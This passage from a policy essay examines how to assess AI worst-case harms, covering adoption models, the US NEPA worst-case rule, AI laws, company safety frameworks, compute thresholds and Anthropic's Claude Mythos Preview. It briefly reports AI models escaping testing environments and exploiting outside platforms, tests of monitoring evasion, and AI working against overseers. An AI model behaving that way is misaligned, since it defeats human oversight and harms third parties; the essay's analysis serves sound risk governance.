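If adoption is irreversible, the advice depends on how society viewed the technology to begin with. At a 20 per cent probability of harm, where a society that could learn nothing would adopt fully, the best first step in the same example is to adopt about 69 per cent. At 26 per cent, where such a society would adopt nothing, the best first step is about 47 per cent. (Some of the formulas printed in Gans's January 2024 draft do not follow from the payoffs it defines, and these percentages come from the payoffs.)

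The models differ in their assumption about how people learn of harm. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that evidence arrives with time, however few sectors use the technology. Gans assumes that it arrives only through use, and calls the alternative "lab learning". Gans then puts both kinds of learning into one model and compares first-period adoption with what it would be if no learning were possible.

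| How people learn about harm | If adoption is reversible | If adoption is irreversible |
|---|---|---|
| Through use | Adopt faster | Slower if optimistic at the start, faster if pessimistic |
| In the lab, as time passes | No change | Slower if optimistic at the start, no change if pessimistic |

Acemoglu and Lensman say they chose their assumption mostly for simplicity, and accept that early adoption might either increase the danger or help people learn. Neither assumption fits every harm. Before anyone outside has access to a model, a laboratory can test whether it gives usable instructions for making a toxin. It cannot easily test what happens to schools when every pupil has a chatbot, because the effect depends on how teachers, pupils and examiners respond to one another. Gans makes a similar distinction and suggests investing in better laboratory methods, because they may be the cheapest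 way to learn.

A check before deployment is a way of learning in the lab, so it is most useful for harms that show up there. Delay without testing or research does little good, either for lab learning or in Acemoglu and Lensman's account, where waiting helps because evidence keeps arriving. A regulator who imposes a pause therefore has to make sure that somebody is gathering evidence.

In Gans's model, a reversible technology is one that people can stop using, which prevents further damage but does not repair what has already happened. The model accounts for this through the size of the damage. If the damage were 100 times the benefit instead of four times, immediate adoption would be worthwhile only when the probability of damage was below about 2 per cent, even for a technology that could be withdrawn the next day. So the advice to learn by using a system depends on estimating beforehand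 how bad the first period could be. Gans is mainly concerned with harms that have precedents, such as job losses, misinformation and cyberattacks, and much less with catastrophes.

*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) models a technology that people learn about both as time passes and as its use grows, and whose use cannot shrink again. The firm in charge knows at least as much as the regulator, and may care less about harm to others or stand to gain more from success. In the model, the regulator's best policy is to cap how far the technology can expand in each period and to revise the cap as evidence comes in. The firm is free to expand more slowly. No other policy gives a better guarantee against the worst combination of what the firm might know and want. If the number of possible levels of use is finite, this is the only policy with that guarantee that the regulator would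 have no reason to abandon later.

This is maximin reasoning applied to a different unknown, the firm's knowledge and motives. The regulator assumes the worst about these but still uses ordinary probabilities for whether the technology is harmful. This avoids the absurdity of treating every conceivable disaster as equally pressing, but it requires a starting probability of harm, which the assessor with a range from 0.0001 to 0.01 does not have. Under such a policy, a severity check before release would help set the first cap, and the regulator would want a new check before each increase in the cap.

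## Which worst cases an assessment must consider

An assessor must decide which harms to consider before estimating how bad they could be. People use "worst case" to mean either the worst imaginable case, which is the most severe outcome anyone can describe, or the credible worst case, which is the most severe outcome with a causal explanation supported by evidence. Lawyers more often speak of reasonably foreseeable harm, which is any harm, mild or severe, that a competent assessor should have anticipated.

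Suppose the welfare agency's fraud tool normally flags 20,000 of a million claims a year. In a credible worst case, a software update might shift the scores so that the tool flags 200,000. Payments on those claims would stop automatically, and an appeals office that clears 500 cases a week would need nearly eight years to get through them. An assessor can check each step against the records of earlier updates, the payment settings and the appeals office's past workload. Anyone who has run such an office would also expect busy officials to come to trust the score and stop reading the files, so this is reasonably foreseeable too.

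The worst imaginable case has no such limit. Although only so many payments can be stopped, an assessor can keep making the consequences worse by adding a cold winter, then a rent strike, then a riot, then a fire that the fire service cannot reach. None of these events is impossible, and an assessor who keeps adding them will eventually describe the death of everyone on Earth. The same method would produce that outcome for a spam filter, so it does not help the assessor judge which of the two systems is more dangerous.

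American environmental regulators once required something close to this exercise, and gave it up after eight years.

### The American worst-case rule

In 1978 the Council on Environmental Quality, the White House body that oversees the National Environmental Policy Act, issued binding regulations for the environmental statements that the act requires from federal agencies. The Federal Register (1986), the government's official journal, reprints the regulation on missing information.

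An agency that found a gap in its knowledge had to say so. If the missing information was essential to the choice and the cost of getting it was not exorbitant, the agency had to get it. If the cost was exorbitant, or nobody knew how to get the information, the agency had to weigh the need for the project against the risk and severity of the possible harm. If it then went ahead, it had to include "a worst case analysis" and indicate how probable that case was.

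*Worst Case Analysis* (Masterman, 1989) describes a modest example from the Council's 1981 guidance, in which a plant would draw in an unknown number of young fish with its cooling water. The responsible agency had to consider the possibility that the project would destroy the fishery.

The courts took the rule much further. The Bureau of Land Management, which manages federal land, was spraying herbicides on forests in Oregon, and nobody had established a safe dose. In 1983 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ordered a worst-case analysis and rejected the Bureau's argument that it only had to analyse probable outcomes. A year later the court found the Bureau's analysis inadequate. It told the Bureau and the Forest Service to assume that the herbicides caused cancer, although the Environmental Protection Agency had approved them and the Bureau had found no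 credible data linking them to cancer at any dose.

Masterman, a lawyer who had been that agency's acting deputy general counsel, argued against the worst-case requirement. But the text of the rule gave the Ninth Circuit some support, because it asked for the worst case and its probability separately. A remote disaster would therefore appear in the statement with a note that it was remote. Makers of medical devices also assume that their software will fail, but software does sometimes fail, whereas the Ninth Circuit made the agencies assume that the hazard itself existed.

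### Evidence instead of a probability threshold

The Council's first proposed fix, in 1983, was to require the analysis only for effects above an initial threshold of probability. Commenters objected that this would drop unlikely catastrophes from the statements, and the Council withdrew the proposal the next year. It then asked the public whether to change the rule itself. Most of the 161 replies reported problems with worst-case analysis. Masterman lists complaints that the task had no limit, that experts in risk analysis did not support it, and that agencies were spending money on fanciful scenarios instead of useful studies. The requirement also conflicted with the "rule of reason", which courts already applied and under which a statement need not discuss remote and highly speculative consequences.

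In April 1986 the Council rescinded the requirement, saying that it could "breed endless hypothesis and speculation". Under the replacement, an agency that could not get the information had to say so, explain why the information mattered, summarise the credible scientific evidence, and evaluate the effects using methods that scientists generally accept. "Reasonably foreseeable" effects still expressly included catastrophic ones of low probability, provided that the analysis was supported by credible scientific evidence, was not based on pure conjecture and stayed within the rule of reason.

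The 1986 filter screens worst cases by evidence, whereas the abandoned proposal screened them by probability. Under the 1986 filter, an assessment must consider a dam collapse with a one-in-a-million chance each year if engineers understand how the dam could fail, but not a disaster that someone puts at 1 per cent with no mechanism or data to support it. This is an advantage for AI, because an assessor who cannot tell whether a probability is 0.0001 or 0.01 cannot apply a threshold of 0.001, but can still ask what evidence there is for each step in a scenario.

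The Council also made two smaller changes. It stopped requiring agencies to state how probable an effect was, though it encouraged them to do so when they had reliable figures. It also began requiring them to report "responsible opposing views" that had scientific credibility, so that an agency could not present only the theory that suited its project.

Some commenters feared that the change would weaken environmental protection. One asked whether worst-case analysis was impossible, or whether agencies were resisting it because they did not want to admit what their favoured programmes might do. The Council replied that its new approach was "less sensational" but more careful, and that it would not give reluctant agencies "an escape route".

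That reply only partly answers the objection. If assessors have to consider only dangers backed by credible evidence, those who never look for evidence have fewer dangers to consider. The Council did keep the duty to obtain essential information unless the cost was exorbitant, but this limited the loophole only when someone knew how to get the evidence. Otherwise, the agency had to rely on theory and its own judgement of which theory was best. *Federal Agency Treatment of Uncertainty in Environmental Impact Statements* (1988), a note in the Michigan Law Review, supported the new rule but expressed doubt that it alone would do much to change how agencies prepared their statements.

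### A ski resort and a herd of deer

The Ninth Circuit kept requiring worst-case analyses after the Council had dropped them, reasoning that the old rule had only restated what the act already required. The dispute reached the Supreme Court in a case about a proposed ski resort on Sandy Butte, a 6,000-foot mountain in Washington State. The largest version would have had 16 lifts and room for 10,500 skiers at a time. The Forest Service could not confidently predict how the resort would affect the local mule deer, partly because nobody knew where people would build on the surrounding land. The Ninth Circuit ordered it to analyse the worst case.

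In *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council* (1989), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously reversed that order. It found that earlier cases had required agencies to describe effects even under great uncertainty, but had never prescribed this method. It also found that the Council on Environmental Quality had good reason to change its mind. The Court quoted the Council's summary of the complaints, including that "one can always conjure up a worse 'worst case'" by adding another variable. Slovic, one of the risk experts the Council quoted, had said that "no one knows how to do a worst case analysis".

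The Court held in the same judgment that the act prohibits uninformed decisions but not unwise ones, which limits what any such document can achieve. The dispute over worst cases was therefore only about what an official must read before deciding. Once the Forest Service had followed the procedure, it could lawfully have approved the resort even if every deer in the herd would be lost.

### What happened to the rule in 2025

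The 1986 test no longer binds federal agencies as a general rule. On January 20, 2025, President Trump revoked the 1977 executive order that had told the Council on Environmental Quality to issue regulations. The Council's *Removal of National Environmental Policy Act Implementing Regulations* (2025) then withdrew all of them, effective April 11, and a final rule with the same title (2026) confirmed the withdrawal the following January. The Council had received about 108,000 comments, some 90,000 of them form letters, and changed nothing in response. It withdrew the regulations because it concluded that it lacked the authority to bind other agencies without the 1977 order, not because it had decided that the evidence test was a bad one.

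The act remains in force and now includes the phrase "reasonably foreseeable." Many agencies issued their own new procedures in the summer of 2025. They can keep the 1986 approach to unlikely catastrophes, but no government-wide regulation requires it.

Courts are also less likely than before to fault an agency for leaving out an awkward worst case. In May 2025, the Supreme Court ruled 8–0 for a federal board that had approved an 88-mile railway in the Uinta Basin, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County, Colorado* (2025). The board did not have to consider the effects of upstream and downstream projects that were separate from the railway in time and place. Linklaters' *SCOTUS Unanimously Limits Judicial Review and Narrows the Scope of NEPA* adds that judges must now accept an agency's choices about scope and detail if they fall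 within a "broad zone of reasonableness".

A similar limit would remove most of the content of an AI assessment, because nearly all the harm a language model could do depends on what someone else does with it, often much later and in another country. Legislators writing AI rules have mostly tried instead to specify which of those later acts the provider should have foreseen.

### What AI laws count as foreseeable

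Under the EU's AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system must evaluate the risks of its intended use and of "reasonably foreseeable misuse". The Act defines this as use outside the intended purpose that may result from reasonably foreseeable human behaviour or interaction with other systems. If a vendor sells the fraud tool to help officials choose which files to read, an office that lets the score decide payments is misusing it in a way the vendor should expect. A neighbouring agency that borrows the tool to rank asylum applications is a harder case. A provider that didn't think of this use can say that nobody would have, and the definition offers little help because it defines foreseeable misuse in terms of foreseeable behaviour.

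The test also works only if the system has an intended purpose to compare the misuse with. A general-purpose model has none, which is one reason the Act regulates such models separately and places duties on the providers of those that pose systemic risks.

California's SB 53 refers to a "foreseeable and material risk" but defines neither adjective. Its definition of catastrophic risk also includes the numerical threshold and short list of conduct described earlier, so a harm can be foreseeable and still fall outside the definition. The Council's 1986 rule states that a low probability does not by itself put a catastrophe out of scope, but SB 53 has no equivalent sentence. A developer could argue that a disaster with a one-in-a-million chance is not "material", while a prosecutor could argue that any risk of killing thousands is. Until a court decides, developers have to interpret the word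 themselves.

### OpenAI's five criteria

Companies also have to choose which dangers to study closely. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* reserves its most demanding procedures for harms that meet all five of its criteria.

| Criterion | Question for the company | A serious harm that could fail it |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible | Can anyone trace a causal path from the model's abilities to severe harm? | One whose mechanism nobody has worked out |
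| Measurable | Is there a test, or could there be one, that tracks the dangerous ability? | A gradual loss of trust in elections |
| Severe | Could the harm reach the company's threshold of severity? | An accident that kills 500 people |
| Net new | Was this outcome out of reach, at this scale or cost, without frontier AI? | Wrongly stopped benefits, which older software can also cause |
| Instantaneous or irremediable | Does the harm strike at once, or is it beyond repair? | Doctors slowly losing skills that retraining could restore |

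The first criterion resembles the American demand for credible evidence. It excludes the riot and the unreachable fire, along with real dangers that nobody has yet explained. The last criterion rests on the sensible idea that a company can respond to a slow, repairable harm after it appears, but such a harm can go unrepaired even if someone could have repaired it at every stage.

Of OpenAI's criteria, "measurable" departs furthest from the American precedent. The 1978 and 1986 rules both required an agency to do extra work when it could not measure something, whereas OpenAI leaves a danger off its main list if no test can track it. The company has a practical reason for this, since a safeguard that takes effect when a model reaches some level of ability requires a way to tell when that has happened. It softens the effect by keeping a second list, of research categories, for areas that might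 cause severe harm but do not yet meet the criteria. Still, the company knows least about the harms that nobody can measure, and a bad surprise seems most likely to come from those.

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, give OpenAI and Meta credit for stating any criteria, but point out that neither company explains why the categories it leaves out fail to meet those criteria.

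### Looking for risks that are not on the list

The same evaluation covers twelve companies' published policies for catastrophic risk. Evaluators at SaferAI, an organisation that rates AI companies' risk management, scored each policy against 65 criteria taken from practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Overall scores ran from 8 to 34 per cent, with a median of 18.

Most of the companies watch for two to four kinds of danger, usually chosen from cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. All twelve scored between 0 and 10 per cent on committing to a process for finding kinds of risk not yet on their lists, where 0 means the policy does not mention such a process and 10 means it barely does. Amazon and G42 suggest that red-teaming, in which people deliberately attack a system to find its faults, may reveal new risks. NVIDIA says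 it may test for "emerging risks". No company describes a search specifically for new categories of harm, so it is unclear how an assessment would come to consider a capability outside the preset categories.

The companies do little better after release, with ten of the twelve scoring 10 per cent or less. Meta scored 75 per cent for saying that it will design new assessments if its work with experts reveals a new catastrophic outcome. But its process starts only when a model could carry out an entire threat scenario, so it could miss harmful abilities below that level.

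Some companies also treat weak evidence as a reason not to assess a risk. Cohere excludes radiological and nuclear risks, along with AI systems that act or copy themselves autonomously, because, it says, studies of how likely these are lack mature methods and clear threat models. That may be a fair description of the studies, but the Council on Environmental Quality rejected much the same reasoning in 1986. It agreed with a commenter that missing information triggers the duty to analyse, and that scientific credibility is only the standard for that analysis. An agency in Cohere's position would have had to say what was missing, summarise the available evidence and evaluate the danger anyway.

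Stelling and colleagues scored policy documents, so a company that searches hard for risks but writes little about it would score badly. Anthropic, for instance, described open-ended red-teaming in 2022, but the evaluators gave no credit for work that its policy did not promise to continue. They scored the May 2025 version of that policy, which Anthropic replaced in February 2026. SaferAI had also helped to write G42's policy. These limitations do little to weaken the result on unknown risks, though. All twelve policies scored close to zero, which leaves much less room for disagreement than a choice between 25 and 50 per cent would.

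### Dark speculation

A search for harms that nobody has thought of has no natural end. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes a search method intended to keep the speculation under control. It sorts catastrophic events into those that people have observed, those they have only imagined, and those that nobody has imagined. Events move only one way, from unimagined to imagined to observed. The method aims to move as many as possible out of the unimagined group before they happen.

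A team of writers writes a detailed story of a catastrophe. A separate group of underwriters, who price possible losses for insurance companies, then estimates how often such an event would happen and how much damage it would do. The organisation running the process combines these figures with estimates for events that have already occurred, publishes the story and the new total, and starts on the next story.

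The American government's Terrorism Risk Insurance Program already does part of this. It sends insurers hypothetical attacks and asks them to estimate their losses from damaged property, interrupted business and injured workers. In one scenario, a car bomb containing 100 pounds of TNT and 15,000 curies of radioactive caesium explodes at a named street corner in Atlanta at 11 in the morning, with the wind blowing in a given direction. Insurers do not have to estimate how likely the attack is. The program is therefore a precedent for estimating severity, but the harder part of the proposal, estimating likelihood, is new.

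If scenario *k* happens λₖ times a year on average and causes a loss of ξₖ each time, the expected loss per year is the sum of λₖ·ξₖ over all scenarios. The figures below are invented for illustration.

| Scenario | Chance per year | Loss if it happens | Expected loss per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| An event of a kind already observed | 1% | $10 billion | $0.1 billion |
| One that analysts have already imagined | 0.1% | $500 billion | $0.5 billion |
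| One that the writers have just thought of | 0.05% | $2 trillion | $1.0 billion |

The first two scenarios give an expected loss of $0.6 billion a year. The third, which is the rarest, raises it to $1.6 billion and accounts for over 60 per cent of that total. An insurer who relied only on past events would have estimated $0.1 billion.

Carpenter and colleagues compare their method with an analyst who doesn't speculate systematically but still thinks of a given scenario with probability π. This analyst's estimate falls short by (1 − π)·λ·ξ on average. If the analyst has a 30 per cent chance of thinking of the third scenario, the average shortfall is $0.7 billion a year.

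Attaching a probability to each story also restores a reason to stop adding misfortunes, which the Ninth Circuit had removed. Suppose the writers take the $10 billion event and add a second failure that doubles the damage but would accompany it only one time in ten. The loss rises to $20 billion, the annual chance falls from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent, and the expected loss drops from $100 million to $20 million. Adding misfortunes to a story usually lowers its expected loss in this way. But if the damage grows faster than the probability shrinks, as it does down the rows of the table, each more extreme story has a higher expected loss than the one before. The writers then have no obvious place to stop, except when the likely findings from another round no longer justify the effort.

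Separating the two groups is meant to prevent exaggeration. People who have spent a month writing about a disaster are likely to find it vivid and overestimate its chances, while an underwriter who hasn't worked on the scenario can estimate its frequency as close to zero. This seems right for burst pipes and hurricanes, but for the largest catastrophes the paper assumes it. In its model, the underwriters' error about frequency shrinks as the imagined catastrophe grows. One could just as easily assume the opposite, since underwriters have the least experience with the largest events.

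A detailed scenario can be useful even if nobody trusts the price put on its harm, because it shows where someone could intervene. A label such as "chemical weapons" on a list of risks does not show this. In one of the paper's examples, a terrorist uses an AI system to find a nerve agent that is cheap to make, gets into a laboratory to produce it, and spreads it through twenty New York subway cars that 5,000 people then ride in. Someone could intervene at each step. For example, the system's provider could watch for the request, and the security services could check laboratories for the ingredients.

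The method provides no way to check its own probabilities. If the true chance of the $2 trillion event is 0.005 per cent a year instead of 0.05 per cent, the total falls from $1.6 billion to $0.7 billion. If it is 0.5 per cent, the total rises to $10.6 billion. Even a century without the event would hardly favour one of the two lower figures over the other, because such a century has a 95 per cent chance of occurring if the annual probability is 0.05 per cent and a 99.5 per cent chance if it is 0.005 per cent.

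The model also treats catastrophes as independent, although Carpenter and colleagues accept that real ones cluster and spread. An attack on the power grid can halt transport and then disrupt financial markets. If each probability is right, these links don't change the expected total, because averages add up the same way whether or not events are independent. But they make it more likely that several disasters strike in the same year, which matters a great deal to whoever has to pay for them.

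Publishing the stories also lets malicious people read them. The paper considers AI systems that work against their overseers and choose actions that no human has written about, and it suggests keeping some scenarios secret for that reason. But secrecy makes it harder for outsiders to notice what the writers have missed.

A list of worst cases will always be incomplete. Writers draw on what they know, so a team of security experts will think of attacks more readily than of a slow failure in the pension system. Varied teams help, but they don't reveal how many cases nobody has imagined, and the $1.6 billion figure leaves those cases out entirely. If the tenth round of stories produces nothing new, the list may be nearly complete, or the writers may have run out of ideas.

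## Why a system's design does not reveal its worst case

An engineer can use a few numbers from a boiler's specification to calculate the most energy it could release. A boiler holding 1,000 kilograms of water at 180°C, in a room at 20°C, can release about 680 megajoules of heat, roughly the energy in 20 litres of petrol. Excluding the burner's fuel, no explosion can release more than that, whatever fails and whoever is operating the boiler. The death toll still depends on who is nearby, but the energy limits how far the blast can reach, so the engineer can mark that area on the site plan and count the people inside it.

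An AI system's specification would list its architecture (the arrangement of calculations inside it), its size and its training data. A developer can describe all three exactly without establishing how much harm the system could do. The system outputs text, a score or a command to another machine, and the harm depends on what that output causes. For example, the same short string of characters could correct a spelling mistake or open the gates of a dam, depending on where it is sent.

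The number of claims limits the harm from the welfare agency's fraud tool, but that limit comes from the agency's payment system. The tool itself may be just a weighted sum of fifty facts about a household. A bank could use the same kind of formula to rank loan applicants, or a shop could use it to decide who gets a discount voucher. An assessor who had only the formula would not know whether a mistake would make someone miss out on a voucher or lose their home.

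### Uses and abilities nobody planned

A general-purpose language model has no single intended use, unlike a boiler, whose designer knows it will heat water. Each deployer chooses a use, often without telling the provider, and may change it a month later, so an assessor has no fixed use from which to predict the consequences.

The model's abilities are also hard to predict from how its developer trained it. In pretraining, the first of two main stages, the model learns to predict text from an enormous collection, and nobody selects which skills it picks up. In the second stage, reinforcement learning, the developer rewards it for doing tasks well, such as repairing a program so that it passes its tests. Skills learned on one task carry over to others. Repairing a program requires noticing how it will handle input its author never expected, and attacking one requires much the same skill. A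 developer that trains a model to program better should therefore expect it to get better at hacking too.

These side effects are uneven, so an overall improvement does not show which dangers have grown. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026, reports that the model was the first to nearly match leading experts at both modelling and designing biological sequences. But it did worse than two earlier, generally weaker Anthropic models at evading the screening meant to stop people from ordering dangerous genetic material, and nobody could have predicted that combination from the model's size.

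### Tools and methods added after release

A language model can become more capable after release even if nobody changes the model itself. People connect it to a web browser, a company's files or a bank account, and they find and publish better ways to instruct it. Programmers also build harnesses, software that gives a model tools, feeds the results back to it and lets it try again.

Repeated attempts can make a rare success almost certain. Suppose a model writes a working attack program in 1 per cent of its attempts. Someone who tries it once will probably conclude that it can't do the job. If the attempts are independent, a harness that runs the model 500 times and tests each result will get at least one working program with a probability of 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 99 per cent. This requires a quick, inexpensive way to recognise a success. An attacker has one when practising on a copy of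 the target's software, but not when trying to make a toxin, because each failure uses up materials and weeks of work.

Careful testers allow for some of this. For its automated biological tests, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview tools and harnesses, rewrote the instructions after studying its failures, removed safeguards that interfered with the tests, and reported the highest score any version achieved. This approach covers the methods the testers knew about in spring 2026, but a method invented a year later could raise the score. Further training can change a model much more than a new harness can, and if the provider has published the weights, anyone with enough computing power can do that training.

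A model's connections can also matter before release. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), a press release from the Governor of California in favour of stricter rules, refers to dozens of recent incidents in which AI models escaped their testing environments and exploited vulnerabilities on outside platforms. A model that can reach the internet during a test can already do harm, so an assessment that starts at launch comes too late. The governor's advisers recommend independent testing at every stage of training, development and deployment.

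### Whether safety belongs to the model

The same model can also do very different amounts of harm depending on who uses it and what defences they meet. The best-known version of this argument is *AI safety is not a model property* (2024), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. It contends that, with a few exceptions, questions about safety are meaningful only if they specify the context in which people will use the model.

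The first example is phishing, in which a criminal sends an email that tricks someone into opening a dangerous link or attachment. The email might mention an urgent deadline and ask the reader to open a file. The text looks like ordinary office email because the malicious part is in the file, which the model never sees. To reliably refuse to write phishing emails, a model would therefore have to refuse to write any emails at all.

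They make a similar point about biological weapons. Information on how to create pathogens is already on the internet, they say, and the hard parts are getting materials, growing cultures without killing them or infecting oneself, and spreading the pathogen. Most of the questions an attacker would ask concern ordinary biology. Their third example is disinformation. A model that refused every request for a falsehood could still summarize news stories accurately, and a propagandist could then present those summaries in a misleading context. They cite research in which true but misleading posts increased vaccine hesitancy 50 times as much as false ones did.

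Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that most defences against misuse must be outside the model, such as the scanners that check incoming email. They also want assessors to measure marginal risk, the harm a model adds beyond what people could already do without it. In a hypothetical example, a gang sends 100,000 phishing emails. For every 10,000 that arrive, emails written by people fool 30 recipients and emails written by a model fool 50. The model therefore adds 200 victims if every email arrives but 10 if a scanner stops 95 per cent of them, so the same model's worst case is 20 times smaller with the scanner.

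Narayanan and Kapoor accept that some content, such as AI-generated child sexual abuse material, is harmful however it is used, and that models should refuse to produce it. They say their argument is mainly about misuse and applies less strongly to accidents and bias. *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* (Cullen, 2024) replied that some safeguards belong in the model and others in the surrounding system or the setting, and that blanket statements excluding either are unhelpful.

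That reply concerns where to put safeguards. On severity, the better reply is that a model's capability limits what a given user can do with it. If a model cannot write a working attack program, a novice cannot get one from it, however poor the victim's defences are. With the same user and defences, a more capable model can do at least as much damage as a weaker one. Narayanan and Kapoor seem to accept this, because they recommend attacking new models in tests to find out what they would let an adversary do, such as automate a whole cyberattack from researching the victim to hiding the traces. These tests would be of little use as early warnings if capability did not matter.

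A system's capability limits how much harm each kind of user could do with it, and the setting determines how close the harm comes to that limit. Anthropic asked people with doctorates in biology to plan a catastrophic biological attack, and none of them produced a plan without critical flaws. Neither did the model working in a harness, but experts consistently produced largely feasible scenarios. Anthropic took this as support for the view that the model multiplies skills people already have. If that is right, the worst case depends on the most skilled person who might want to misuse the model, and that person cannot be identified from the system's specification. Anthropic adds that whether measured help leads to real danger depends on things that are hard to quantify, including hands-on laboratory knowledge and the difficulty of obtaining materials.

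One example in the 2024 essay is out of date. The essay treated a model's biological advice as roughly what a search engine would provide, but two years later Anthropic judged that Mythos Preview could give specific, actionable information that might save even experts substantial time. The essay's general argument does not depend on the old estimate, but the example is now less reassuring.

### Training compute as a stand-in

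Legislators need a measure they can apply before a model is tested, and many have chosen training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used in training. California's SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ poses a systemic risk. A developer can count the operations in advance, and anyone can compare the total with the statute's threshold. A threshold also spares smaller companies. The California Assembly lists the exclusion of models below the threshold among the changes that narrowed SB 53 in response to opponents' concerns.

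Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in 2024 that policymakers had no meaningful basis for picking a threshold and had converged on 10²⁶ operations "rather arbitrarily". That threshold does not measure how much harm a narrow system can do. A simple formula with fifty inputs, fitted to a million old claims, can cause thousands of families to lose their homes. Fitting it takes perhaps 10¹⁰ operations, which a laptop can do in seconds and which is 10¹⁶ times smaller than California's threshold.

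More training generally produces a more capable model, but a disclosure from Anthropic weakens the case for relying on compute even for frontier models. In December 2026, Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. This figure includes reinforcement learning, according to backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong. If so, most of the company's 2026 models would fall below the threshold that California uses to identify frontier models.

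"Most" leaves room for exceptions, and according to a reply in the same discussion, the largest models, Mythos and Fable, may well have used more than 10²⁶, in which case the threshold still catches the models that matter most. But outsiders' guesses about how much compute leading models use have varied widely. A few days before the disclosure, David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected that a proposed federal threshold of 10²⁵ would burden small developers. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports that Sacks put leading models at roughly 10²⁷, more than ten times what Anthropic used for most of its models.

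Better training methods also reduce the compute needed to reach a given ability, so a fixed compute threshold catches fewer models with that ability over time. The reply on LessWrong gives an example with guessed figures. If an earlier model took 3 × 10²⁶ operations and new methods are three times as efficient, a developer could now match it with 10²⁶. The earlier model would have been well above California's threshold, but its equally capable and equally dangerous successor would be right at it. backslashN and others in the discussion infer that a secret project could be smaller than planners had assumed, which worries people who hope to enforce an international slowdown by monitoring large computing centres.

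### A closer measure with the same fault

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested that each company adopt limits based on pretraining loss and other measurements, and promise not to cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Pretraining loss measures how well a model predicts text at the end of the first training stage, and lower is better. Its advantage over compute is that it reflects better methods as well as bigger computers.

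But loss leaves out the second stage, reinforcement learning, and Kaplan names this as one drawback of basing a limit on loss. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports the figures Kaplan used to show how much this omission matters. The scores below come from Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one number.

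| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

The first three models have almost identical losses, but their scores differ by 22 points. A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and let through o3, the more capable model. Three Anthropic models (Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet) also had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140. Kaplan concludes that loss tends to give a lower bound on capability "but not an upper bound", and assessing the worst case requires an upper bound.

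A limit on loss might even make matters worse, because companies could respond by doing less pretraining and much more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is potentially less safe. Kaplan would instead combine a capability score taken after training, direct tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research, with outside auditors working inside the companies. All of these require a finished or nearly finished model. A capability score also doesn't measure harm directly, since a point gained in mathematics counts the same as a point gained in breaking into computers.

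Regulators can still use compute as an easy way to decide which models to examine first, before anyone has tested them. But compute is a poor measure of how severe a model's harms could be, and falling below a compute threshold is no reason for a developer to conclude that its model is harmless.

### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic's handling of Claude Mythos Preview is a good test of these arguments because the company discovered a severe danger that was not apparent from the model's design or singled out in Anthropic's policy.

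Early signs during training suggested that the model would be very capable in general. Anthropic says this worried it enough that, for the first time, it held a 24-hour review before letting staff use a new model widely, to make sure the model would not damage the company's own systems. Staff began using an early version on 24 February 2026. In testing, they found that it could discover and exploit zero-day vulnerabilities (flaws unknown to a program's maker) in major operating systems and web browsers without human guidance.

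Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* reports that Mythos Preview reproduced known vulnerabilities and wrote a working demonstration of an attack at the first attempt in 83.1 per cent of cases. It found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for exceptional security, that would let an attacker remotely crash any machine running it. It also found several flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the software on most of the world's servers, and combined them into an attack that gave full control of a machine. Anthropic's previous public model, Claude Opus 4.6, had found about 500 zero-days in open-source software. Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that looks for such dangers, said that Mythos Preview could find "tens of thousands".

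These abilities came from general improvement, and the company had not set out to build a hacking tool. In January, an assessor with a complete description of the model's architecture and training would have had no particular reason to expect the model to find a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD that spring.

On 7 April Anthropic announced that it would not make the model generally available. It gave access to more than 40 organisations, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase and the Linux Foundation, to find and fix flaws in their own code and in open-source software. The company offered them up to $100 million in free use and gave $4 million to groups that work on open-source security. It wanted to give defenders a head start, which Graham expected to last only six to 18 months before other companies released comparable models. A source told Axios that OpenAI was already finishing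 a similar model for a small group of customers.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* did not require any of this. A footnote in the system card states that the decision "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements". The card's summary of catastrophic risk under that policy has headings for known chemical and biological weapons, novel ones, models that act against their developer's intentions, and automated research, but none for cyberattacks. Anthropic concluded that the risks under these headings remained low, and it thought that the risk from novel biological weapons would have stayed low even after a general release.

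Anthropic's formal assessment was reassuring, but the company held the model back for a reason outside that assessment. This was arguably good judgement, since a company that looked only at its checklist would have released the model. But no rule in the policy required the decision or would have prevented a release, and a competitor with the same checklist and a tighter budget might well have gone ahead. Outsiders also cannot tell from the policy what would lead Anthropic to hold back its next model.

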